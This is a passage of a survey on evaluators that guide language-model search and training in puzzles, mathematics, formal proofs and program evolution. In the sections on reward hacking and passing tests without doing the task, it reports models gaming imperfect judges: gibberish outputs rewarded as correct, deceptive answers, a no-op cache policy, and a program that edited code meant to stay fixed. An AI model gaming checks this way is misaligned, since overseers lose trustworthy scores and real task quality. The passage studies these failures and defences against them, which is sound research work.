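Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, tried to improve the evaluator without any correct labels. Their method, self-taught lookahead, relies on the fact that states get easier to judge towards the end. Anyone can see that 4 and 6 make 24, while 4, 4 and 10 take more thought. So the method scores a state by looking one step ahead and taking the best score it finds there:

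y(s) = γ × max V(s′)

s′ ranges over the states reachable from s in one step, V is the current evaluator's score, and γ is a discount factor that can make distant rewards count for less. The evaluator then trains with y(s) as its target. In the first round, the easy judgement about 4 and 6 raises the score of the state 4, 4, 10. In the next round, that score can raise the score of 4, 9, 10, 13. The model also learns to write down the best next step and its result before it gives a number, so that later it can predict one step ahead without the search taking that step.

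GPT-4o proposed the steps, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters evaluated them. After four rounds of training on 25 puzzles each, search with the small evaluator matched or beat search with GPT-4o as evaluator on 48 puzzles from the training rounds and on 48 harder new ones. Its performance on the new puzzles fell at first and then recovered. Mendes and Ritter suspect it fell because the model had seen too few examples in the early rounds, and the more accurate scores from finished puzzles had not yet propagated back to earlier steps. They also ran the search with an exact evaluator, a short recursive program like the one described above, to measure the most that a better evaluator could add with the same generator.

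This training used no known answers, unlike TS-LLM, an earlier system that learned its value function from the outcomes of finished attempts. But a method that learns from its own scores can only extend what the evaluator already gets right. In Game of 24, the end of the puzzle is simple arithmetic, so training can carry reliable scores from there back to earlier steps. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Mendes and Ritter found that further rounds of training added nothing, because the model could not predict more than one page ahead. One round still raised the success rate from 26.4% to 36.6% with GPT-3.5 choosing the actions, compared with 40.6% when GPT-4o was the evaluator.

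Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, remove the evaluation prompts. They score each state by dividing its depth by the probability the generator gave to the steps leading there, and extend the state with the lowest score. If a solution lies three steps down and each step had a probability of 0.5, its score is 3 ÷ 0.125 = 24, and the search will reach some finished answer after extending at most 24 states. If the first step had a probability of only 0.01, the limit rises to 1,200. With a fixed number of queries, the method matched or beat the two search procedures from Tree of Thoughts on Blocksworld, logical deduction and sorting lists.

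The guarantee covers only reaching a finished answer, which may be wrong. The search returns the first finished answer it reaches, so a generator that assigns high probability to a wrong step will quickly lead it to a wrong answer.

### Reasoning models that search in their own text

Newer models do much of this without a search program. A reasoning model works by trial and error in one long text before it answers, proposing steps, evaluating them and backtracking. The evaluations are part of that text, so nobody has to turn them into scores.

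In early 2025 this did not yet work well on hard puzzles. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of Game of 24 puzzles and 27% of a harder one. It rarely made arithmetic mistakes, but more often failed to find a solution and answered that none existed, which amounts to labelling the opening state "impossible". Newer models did little better on the harder set, and some kept reasoning until they crashed or stopped without a solution.

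*A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested the next generation of models on an easier and a harder set of puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of the easier set and 65% of the harder one, OpenAI's o3 solved 85% and 22%, and DeepSeek R1 solved 62% and 32%. The models rarely broke the rules, for example by leaving a number out. But on the harder puzzles, the reasoning sometimes continued without end, and miscalculations seemed to become more frequent as it went on.

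*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a much higher solve rate, 99.2%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a method that chooses perspectives for the model to reason from. The method needed an average of only 1.13 perspectives per puzzle, so it did little searching among alternatives. The result comes from a single run on a different collection of puzzles. The choice of puzzles may account for much of the difference, since the same model can score 85% on one set and 22% on another.

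Newer models have since overtaken these, so the scores here are weak evidence of how the best current systems would do. A model that can run code doesn't need to be good at the puzzle, because the exhaustive check takes only 3,888 calculations.

Training can directly address the habit of giving up on solvable puzzles. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) trains models to recognise problems that have no solution, which risks making them refuse problems that do have one. As evidence against this, it describes a trained DeepSeek model that was given 4, 4, 6 and 12 and correctly answered (12 − 4 − 4) × 6. But this is a single example, and measuring an error rate would require many solvable and unsolvable puzzles. These would be easy to produce for Game of 24, since the exact evaluator can label any four numbers as solvable or not.

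## Mathematics problems, where only the final answer can be checked

A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? A language model might call the numerator x, write the denominator as 3x − 7, and solve x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to get 14. A program can compare that 14 with a stored answer and confirm some of the algebra, such as the step from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. But no simple rule can check whether 3x − 7 matches the words "7 less than three times its numerator". If the model had written 7 − 3x instead, its answer would be wrong even if all the later algebra were correct.

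*ProcessBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, lists the errors its annotators looked for, including wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions. A solution that fails to consider negative numbers may contain no false sentence for a program to find. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that anyone can read all of such a solution. Determining whether each step is valid, however, may take a human expert or formal verification. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks steps by program, but only by making each step an operation with declared input and output types. Machine-checked proofs also depend on a formal language, which ordinary solutions don't use.

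Pruning is also less safe in mathematical text than in Sudoku. Long's solver could only add digits, so a broken rule stayed broken, but a model can write a wrong line, notice it and correct it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench contain at least one wrong step but still end with the right answer. Presumably the model corrected its mistake in some of these solutions and was lucky in others, but the final answer alone can't distinguish the two cases.

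### Three hours or 180 minutes

Comparing final answers requires a reference answer. Researchers have one for training problems and benchmarks, but someone with a new problem usually doesn't. A program can check a finished Sudoku without knowing the solution, but when a mathematics problem has no reference answer, even a complete answer needs some other evaluator.

Comparing a model's answer with a reference also produces errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs that do this, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Those verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. When the programs accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of four mathematics datasets. They could fail to match 0.5π with 90°,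 or 3 hours with 180 minutes. They missed a larger share of right answers when a stronger model wrote them, because the problems that only a strong model can solve tend to have more complicated answers.

These misses also affect the scores of unfinished solutions. If a state leads to the right answer 70% of the time and the program recognises 86% of right answers, the state's measured value will be about 0.60. The loss is harmless if it is proportionally the same for every state. But a step that converts hours into minutes could cause every right answer that follows it to be marked wrong.

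A language model can recognise more equivalent forms of an answer than a program can. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which the program checks every answer first and a small language model rechecks only those the program rejects. When they used this hybrid to give rewards in reinforcement learning, the trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the program alone gave the rewards.

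They then trained the small judge further on examples of right and wrong verdicts, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set but worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 rounds of training, the rewards jumped while GPT-4o's grades for the same answers fell steeply. The model in training had learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct. This is over-optimisation, in which selecting hard for an imperfect score raises the score while real quality falls.

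Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on a range of judges. One kind, "answer explanation", fooled Qwen2.5-Math-7B 61.6% of the time. Size helped, but not reliably. Across all the attacks, a general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the deceptive answers, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%. The most robust judges were xVerify models, which output a verdict without writing any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning makes a judge easier to attack because a deceptive phrase can steer the reasoning before the judge reaches a verdict.

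All these judges had the reference answer in front of them, so their task was much easier than judging a step.

### People label 800,000 steps

An evaluator for steps has to learn from labeled examples, and the most direct way to get the labels is to ask people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 problems. People marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion.

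To avoid collecting labels for obvious mistakes, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that their latest evaluator rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The evaluator must have misjudged at least one step in each. In an experiment with smaller models, a similar selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

The process reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of those probabilities is the solution's score. Selecting from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than both a majority vote and an outcome reward model, and its lead widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process model got 72.9% right, the outcome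 model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so comparing them didn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels worked better than training on outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than those from matching final answers, because matching gives credit to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

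These results are good evidence that step labels improve the choice among finished solutions, but Lightman and colleagues did not use the process model to guide a search through unfinished ones.

### Eight attempts to finish the solution

Human labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with rollouts. A language model called the completer continues from a step to a final answer N times, and a program compares each answer aⱼ with the reference answer a*. The step's label is then one of the following:

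soft label = (number of j with aⱼ = a*) / N

hard label = 1 if any aⱼ = a*, otherwise 0

If the completer continues the fraction problem from 5x = 2(3x − 7) eight times and six of the endings give 14, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75, the same kind of estimate as the earlier 14 successes out of 20. Wang and colleagues used eight completions for each step and trained their evaluator on the hard labels, which were easier to fit into standard software. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead uses the soft estimate as the training target, which preserves the difference between one success and eight.

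Neither label measures whether the step is valid. Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and the model cancels the two 6s to get 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid, since it would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. If the completer repeats 1/4 every time, both labels are 1, and the evaluator learns to score cancelling digits as a good step.

A wrong step can also get a good label because the completer repairs it. If the completer recovers from a mistake in only 10% of its attempts, at least one of eight attempts will succeed about 57% of the time, and the hard label will be 1. On difficult problems, a correct step can just as easily get a bad label. If the step leaves so much work that the completer succeeds in only 5% of attempts, all eight will fail about 66% of the time, and the step will get a 0.

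How bad this is depends on what the evaluator is for. A state from which the model usually recovers does have a high V(s), and a search aimed only at the right final answer should keep it. The label is wrong when someone uses it to find faulty reasoning, or when a different model that is less able to recover has to finish the solution.

Even with these labels, the evaluator helped choose among 256 finished solutions. When LLaMA2-70B wrote solutions to 500 competition problems, the evaluator chose a correct answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. On easier grade-school problems, its lead over the outcome reward model was smaller, 93.2% to 91.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that outcome labels are sufficient there because the solutions have fewer steps.

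### Finding the first mistake

ProcessBench directly tests whether an evaluator can judge the validity of a solution's steps. The evaluator reads a complete solution and outputs the position of the earliest error, or −1 if every step is correct. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions, many to competition problems, with errors marked by human experts. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the evaluator's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. An evaluator that approves every solution scores 0 because its accuracy on flawed solutions is 0.

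*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises the original results as showing that the process reward models of the time generalised poorly to harder problems. They often did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step, and worse than a model trained on PRM800K's human labels.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, traces part of the problem to rollouts. It reports that rollout labels produced weaker evaluators than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. The team then filtered 860,000 examples, keeping the roughly 40% where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error. An evaluator trained on these examples did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for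 the full set.

But the three evaluators were almost equally good at choosing among finished solutions. This makes sense because best-of-n is scored only on whether the final answer is right, and rollout labels measure the chance of reaching a right answer. An evaluator can therefore get better at finding errors without choosing better final answers, which is how people have tested evaluators so far.

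Results from September 2026 still favour large sets of human-quality step labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the Qwen team's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall F1 on ProcessBench. The paper's new training method beat it by 4.2% on the benchmark's MATH subset, and beat ordinary supervised training in the same setup by 9.2%. An evaluator trained on automatically guessed labels got a very low F1.

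### Half of the accepted steps are wrong

An evaluator is much less useful on hard problems, where right steps are rare and good evaluation matters most, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a search generates 1,000 candidate steps, of which 100 are right, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the right steps and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 90 right steps and 90 wrong ones, so half of the steps it accepts are wrong, although it judges 90% of all candidates correctly. If 500 of the candidates were right, it would accept 450 right steps and 50 wrong ones, so only 10% of the accepted steps would be wrong.

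A second, independent check would leave 81 right steps and 9 wrong ones. Search checks a solution repeatedly as it grows, but usually with the same evaluator, which is likely to miss the same mistake again.

Generating more candidates can worsen the results of a search that keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 1% of wrong steps score higher than every right step. If 90 of 100 candidates are wrong, about one will outrank the right steps, and a beam of eight will still have room for right steps. If 900 of 1,000 are wrong, about nine will outrank them, enough to fill the beam.

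In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, tree search needed an evaluator about 90% accurate, which shows how sensitive search is to these errors. They started with an evaluator that had access to the correct results, then reversed its scores at random with a chosen probability. A model wrote short programs to solve grade-school mathematics problems or query a database, and in tree search it added one line or clause at a time. When the evaluator was at most 80% accurate, tree search did consistently worse than re-ranking complete programs. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mostly because it kept completing programs to score their beginnings.

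With a real evaluator, the gains on mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance. When GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluated programs after seeing their output, re-ranking reached 47.6% and tree search reached 51.0%. Tree search was so slow that it was tested on only 100 problems. Even with a perfect evaluator, the difference between 64.1% and 73.0% was not statistically significant on a sample of that size.

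Chen and colleagues also found an easy way to improve an evaluator. In half of a sample of 50 wrong comparisons between database queries, the language model had preferred a query that couldn't run. They gave such queries a score of 0 and showed the model the results of running the others. On one database benchmark, the share of pairs that the CodeLlama-13B model ranked correctly rose from 58.2% to 83.6%. On mathematics problems it rose only from 62.2% to 70.6%, presumably because a program can run without errors even when it is based on a misreading of the problem.

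### Search loses to plain repetition

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes separate solutions, as the number of attempts increased. A problem counted as solved if any of the final solutions was right. The two evaluators were a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and a value model.

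Search usually beat repeated sampling with one final solution but fell behind with 32, most of all on hard problems. The table gives search's lead in percentage points, using the value model and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath as generator.

| Competition problems | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, the easiest | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
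| Level 5, the hardest | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, after training only on Levels 1–4 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search lost to repeated sampling even though it used more computation. For each solution it kept, it generated eight candidates at every step, so it produced far more text.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed the partial solutions many times and checked whether any completion reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches, the generator had produced usable partial solutions at some step, but the value model ranked all of them too low to keep. This happened most often when few of the candidates were usable, as the arithmetic above would predict.

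The search kept a usable candidate more often when it chose candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. The improvement was about 6 percentage points on the competition problems and 11 on problems unlike those in training. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the search had relied too heavily on the evaluator's scores.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to search, because it assumes someone can recognise the right solution among 32. On a new problem with no reference answer, an evaluator or a vote has to make that choice, and repeated sampling loses part of its advantage. The models were also small, and Yu and colleagues noticed that some of the Math-Shepherd data was noisy or lacked labels. They did not test whether larger evaluators with better training data might delay the point where search falls behind.

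### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics largely by rewarding correct final answers. Its 2025 paper on the model lists MCTS and process reward models, which are learned evaluators of intermediate steps, among the team's unsuccessful attempts.

The team gave three objections to process rewards. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, since labels from models were not good enough and people can't supply labels on the necessary scale. And once a learned model gives the rewards, the model in training finds ways to exploit it, so the reward model has to be retrained, which complicates the whole process. The team accepted that a process reward model can help to re-rank answers or guide a search, but considered the benefit too small to justify the extra computation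 during the team's own training.

Text offers MCTS vastly more possible moves than chess does, so the team limited how often the search could extend each state. The search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. It also depended on a value model to guide every step, and the team found a good one difficult to train. The paper gives no figures for either attempt, so it reports the team's experience but doesn't prove that the methods can't work.

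Some earlier evidence favored using step scores in training. Wang and colleagues, some of them at DeepSeek, had used their step scores as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome reward model supplied the rewards.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) answers the objection about labels more directly. A language model checks each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides whether each step is correct, without a reference answer. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves, and their labels matched the majority vote on 89% of them and a single check on 76%. An evaluator trained on the majority labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a checker that had seen the right answer. The researchers think that seeing the answer led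 the checker to approve bad steps in solutions that ended correctly, a fault that rollout labels share.

They then used an evaluator of this kind to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the rewards came from matching final answers. But the evaluator wrote out its judgement of every step and then gave a single verdict on the whole solution, and only that verdict was used as the reward. Training with an evaluator that judged the steps without explaining its reasons gave only 44.1%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the written explanations. Some of the benchmarks are also small. On each of two sets of 30 competition problems, the improvement over answer matching was one problem.

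Rahman and colleagues also found the model exploiting the evaluator, which was the third objection. Part of their defence was to give no reward to answers in the wrong format. Their results suggest that DeepSeek was too pessimistic about labels, but they don't resolve its concern about exploitation.

### Law, medicine and long solutions

Most of the evidence for scoring steps comes from mathematics. Lee and colleagues tested whether the advantage of scoring steps extends to other subjects, using MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both outcome and process reward models. A discriminative version outputs only a score, while a generative version writes out its reasoning before the verdict. They then used all four models to choose among complete solutions.

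The discriminative process model beat the discriminative outcome model on mathematics problems with PRM800K's human labels, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Across the 14 subjects, the two did about equally well, the generative process model did worst, and the generative outcome model did best. The generative outcome model also did best on a separate set of graduate-level science questions, and it matched or beat the generative process model on medical and legal questions.

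Lee and colleagues' first explanation is that longer solutions give a process model more chances to make a mistake. If the model has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, independently of the others, a correct 10-step solution passes every check 82% of the time, and a correct 30-step solution 55% of the time. In subjects with longer solutions, the generative process model tended to gain less over a majority vote, while both outcome models tended to gain more.

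The training also led the process models to treat every step after a wrong one as wrong, so they were especially bad at judging solutions that recover from an error. The larger process models were worse at this than the smaller ones. The outcome models did better on these solutions. Their performance dropped when the researchers replaced the reasoning with steps from other solutions, so they weren't simply recognising correct answers.

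The labels were another problem. Human experts in law and medicine are expensive, so a language model had labelled the steps in the 14 subjects. When Lee and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative process model deteriorated quickly. The generative model was less affected by such noise, but its training excluded any example where its written checks disagreed with the step labels. This removed many of the long solutions, so the model was trained on fewer of the cases where it later performed worst.

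The generative outcome model looks like the better choice for re-ranking finished answers outside mathematics, although it took about 100 times as long per solution as a discriminative model. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the outcome models could score unfinished solutions, which search requires. A model trained only on complete solutions may do this badly. All the questions in the study, including those in law and medicine, had an answer key, so the training could rely on knowing which final answers were right.

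## Formal proofs and programs, where exact checks serve hard tasks

Rules can check every step of a research mathematics proof written in a formal language, just as they can for a Sudoku, although they cannot check every step of an exam problem in algebra. In the proof assistant Lean, people write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. The kernel needs no answer key, and it checks a new theorem in the same way as a classroom exercise.

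*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, Aristotle and AxiomProver, have each used Lean to formalise solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AxiomProver also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates.

### Two legal tactics

A step in a Lean proof is usually a tactic, a command that either proves the current goal or replaces it with new goals. Between tactics, Lean shows the proof state, which lists the known facts and whatever is left to prove. Here is a small one:

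```
n : ℕ
h : n < 5
⊢ n < 3 ∨ n < 10
```

The first two lines state that n is a natural number and that it is less than 5. The goal, after the symbol ⊢, is to prove that n is less than 3 or less than 10. Proving either half is enough. The tactic `right` chooses the second half and leaves the goal n < 10. This follows from n < 5, so `omega`, a tactic for routine arithmetic, completes the proof. The tactic `left` chooses the first half and leaves n < 3, which has no proof because n could be 3 or 4. (Applied at the start, `omega` would prove the whole goal by itself, but the longer route is more instructive.)

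Lean accepts both `left` and `right`. Each follows the rule for "or" and leaves exactly one goal. But `left` leads to a dead end, like the legal digit that ruined Long's Sudoku board. Lean's check establishes that a step is valid, but not how far the proof is from complete or whether it can be completed.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. A program therefore can't always tell whether an unfinished proof can be completed, though it could do so for a small Sudoku by trying every completion. A program could reject the goal n < 3 by trying n = 3, but most goals in serious proofs are harder to refute.

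Some valid tactics only lead back to an earlier goal. One tactic could swap the two halves of the "or", and the next could swap them back. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a Lean prover that discards any tactic leading to a goal equivalent to an earlier one on the same path. In a representative run, this removed 18% of the otherwise valid tactics.

### Scoring a proof that isn't finished

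A prover that searches step by step therefore needs a second evaluator to estimate which valid states are promising. *TreeThink* offers eight evaluators, only one of which is the proof assistant's yes-or-no verdict. That one is mainly for finished rollouts, where a yes or no is enough.

The cheapest estimate is the generator's own probability for its tactics, and one version adjusts it for length:

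V(s) = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

Here L is the number of tactics so far, p₁ to p_L are their probabilities, and α controls the adjustment. Suppose one path has two tactics with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has six with a probability of 0.7 each. With α = 0 there is no adjustment, and the scores are −1.39 and −2.14, so the short path ranks higher. With α = 1 they are −0.69 and −0.36, so the long path ranks higher. Raising α makes the search go deeper. But the formula doesn't use the remaining goal, so a tactic such as `left` gets a good score whenever the generator gives it a high probability.

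A novelty bonus rewards the search whenever it reaches a new proof state, so the search still gets feedback during the long stretches when no proof has succeeded. The bonus discourages revisiting old states, but it can't help choose between the tactics `left` and `right`, since both lead to new states.

The other evaluators are models that read the proof. A reward model can score either the whole proof so far or only the latest step. A prompted judge receives the current goals, the tactic and the goals already solved, and gives a mark, say from 0 to 20. In a tournament, a judge compares candidates in pairs, and each candidate's score depends on the round in which it loses, so the second-best candidate can get one of the lowest scores if it meets the best one in the first round. A competent judge should at least detect that n < 5 doesn't imply n < 3, which the probabilities and the novelty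 bonus can't show.

*TreeThink*'s tests of formal proof used only the length-adjusted probabilities. The tests ran on miniF2F, a set of competition and undergraduate problems, in three proof assistants, with a different generator for each. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring state in the tree. The MCTS version scores new states directly instead of running rollouts.

| Proof assistant | One complete attempt | Best-first search | MCTS |
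|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 49.4% | 54.9% | 57.4% |
| Isabelle | 42.2% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Rocq | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Search helped in all three, even with an evaluator that ignores the goal. However, each search could extend up to 512 states with three candidates for each, so comparing it with a single attempt favors search. These were also single runs, and the gaps between the two search methods are small enough to be due to chance.

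### Learning how many steps remain

A learned value can directly estimate the distance to the end. Kripner and Straka based their search closely on that of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. In their system, a complete proof receives a reward of −d, where d is the proof's depth, the number of tactics on its longest branch. The value model predicts the same quantity for the rest of the proof. In the two-tactic proof above, the correct value is −2 at the start and −1 after `right`.

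Depth differs from length because some tactics split a goal. For example, a proof by induction has a base case and an inductive step, and the search can work on each separately. If the base case needs three more tactics and the inductive step needs five, the depth from the split onwards is 1 + 5 = 6, although that part of the proof uses nine tactics. The reward thus favours proofs that divide the work into short, separate parts.

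The value model first trained on about 258,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, each labeled with its distance to the end of the proof. It then trained on proofs the prover had found. Lean had checked every step of these proofs, so their labels, unlike Math-Shepherd's, can't reward invalid reasoning.

The labels can still count useless steps. To reduce this, Kripner and Straka wrote a program that tries deleting each tactic and uses Lean to check whether the rest of the proof still works. It would delete `right` from the example, because `omega` works without it. In a representative run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

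All the training examples come from proofs that succeeded, so the model never trains on a goal like n < 3 labeled as hopeless. It can learn to score such goals low only by generalizing from successful proofs, so it may give a good score to a dead end that resembles an ordinary goal.

AlphaProof used the same general approach on a far larger scale. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a language model translated about a million informal problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs and trained its language model on each verified one. During the contest, it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts AlphaProof's general training set at 80 million problems.

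At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

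Kripner and Straka did not test their prover, NanoProof, without its learned value, so these results don't show how much that value contributed. NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems with 16 attempts at each, while BFS-Prover, which uses best-first search and no learned value, reached 72.95%. But BFS-Prover started from a much larger pretrained language model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the evaluators.

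Some of the strongest provers write whole proofs instead of building a search tree from single tactics. Goedel-Prover-V2, which uses a language model that reasons at length, solved 88.1% of problems with 32 attempts per problem. Repeated sampling works particularly well for proofs because the kernel can identify any correct one. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete with large language models given equal computing power.

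The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if a translation changes the meaning of a problem, a valid proof may prove the wrong thing. The surrounding software can also fail. Kripner and Straka found that the interface between their prover and Lean had accepted some invalid proofs. They fixed the fault, and they also export every finished proof as a standalone file and recheck it with Lean.

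### Scoring programs by running them

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, searches for programs instead of proofs. The user supplies a complete but possibly crude program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function called `evaluate`, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. If the task is to find the largest graph with a certain property, for example, `evaluate` runs the program to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

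In each round, language models read some earlier programs and their scores, and propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs, stores them with their new scores, and builds on the more promising ones in later rounds. The user can also set up a series of increasingly hard tests, so that a weak program fails early and uses little compute.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve for a problem in algebraic geometry, describes the state as a Python program and the actions as edits to it. Every candidate is a complete program, so no evaluator has to judge half-written code. Unlike best-of-n, AlphaEvolve builds on what earlier candidates got right.

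This avoids only part of the problem of estimating value. The score measures how good a program is now, but the search also has to guess which program is worth editing. A mediocre program with a new idea may be a better starting point than the highest-scoring one, so AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of programs instead of only the top scorers.

The form of the score matters for the same reason. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, one of which asks for cylinders that all touch one another. For this problem, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the cylinders that touch. A count treats two cylinders that nearly touch the same as two that are far apart, so the score doesn't improve as they get closer until they touch.

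AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. In 11 dimensions, the system found a way to arrange 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Novikov and colleagues report that, across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

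It also improved the rule Google uses to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has found able to run the job, so a bad rule could only make the assignments less efficient.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A specification defines what a program must do on every permitted input, while tests cover only some of those inputs. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at intervals of 0.1 from 0 to 1. The function x² − 0.1x passes every check but equals −0.0025 at x = 0.05. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit this kind of gap when an evaluator checked a condition only at separate points instead of over the whole range.

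*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) provides a clearer case. A language model stores data about earlier tokens in a KV cache, and when memory is short, an eviction policy determines which tokens to keep. The researchers searched for better policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. It found a "no-op", a program that did not shrink the cache to the required size. The evaluator had accepted the program's list of tokens to keep without checking that its length matched the memory budget. The researchers added the check, repaired the affected programs and tested them again.

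In a second incident, a program exploited the code that was supposed to stay fixed. OpenEvolve did not enforce the boundary around the editable part when it applied edits, and its default prompt to the language model did not mention the boundary. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread its trick to later candidates. The paper's system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read the code of every candidate that passes, and it bars suspicious ones from becoming parents. This may catch cheating that the tests miss, but the second agent is a prompted evaluator and can also make mistakes.

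Where a mistake would be serious, people have not relied on tests alone. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code that runs Google's language models, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct on all possible inputs.

A formal proof can also serve as an exact check. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces built from a prime number. The evaluator tested each construction on many large primes, but such tests can't establish that a construction works for infinitely many. For one three-dimensional construction, Google's Deep Think system wrote a general proof and AlphaProof turned it into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

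### What an automatic evaluator requires

Novikov and colleagues describe automatic evaluation as both a key advantage of AlphaEvolve and a limitation, since it excludes tasks that need experiments by hand. They allow a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as how simple a program is, but these grades are judgements that running the program can't confirm.

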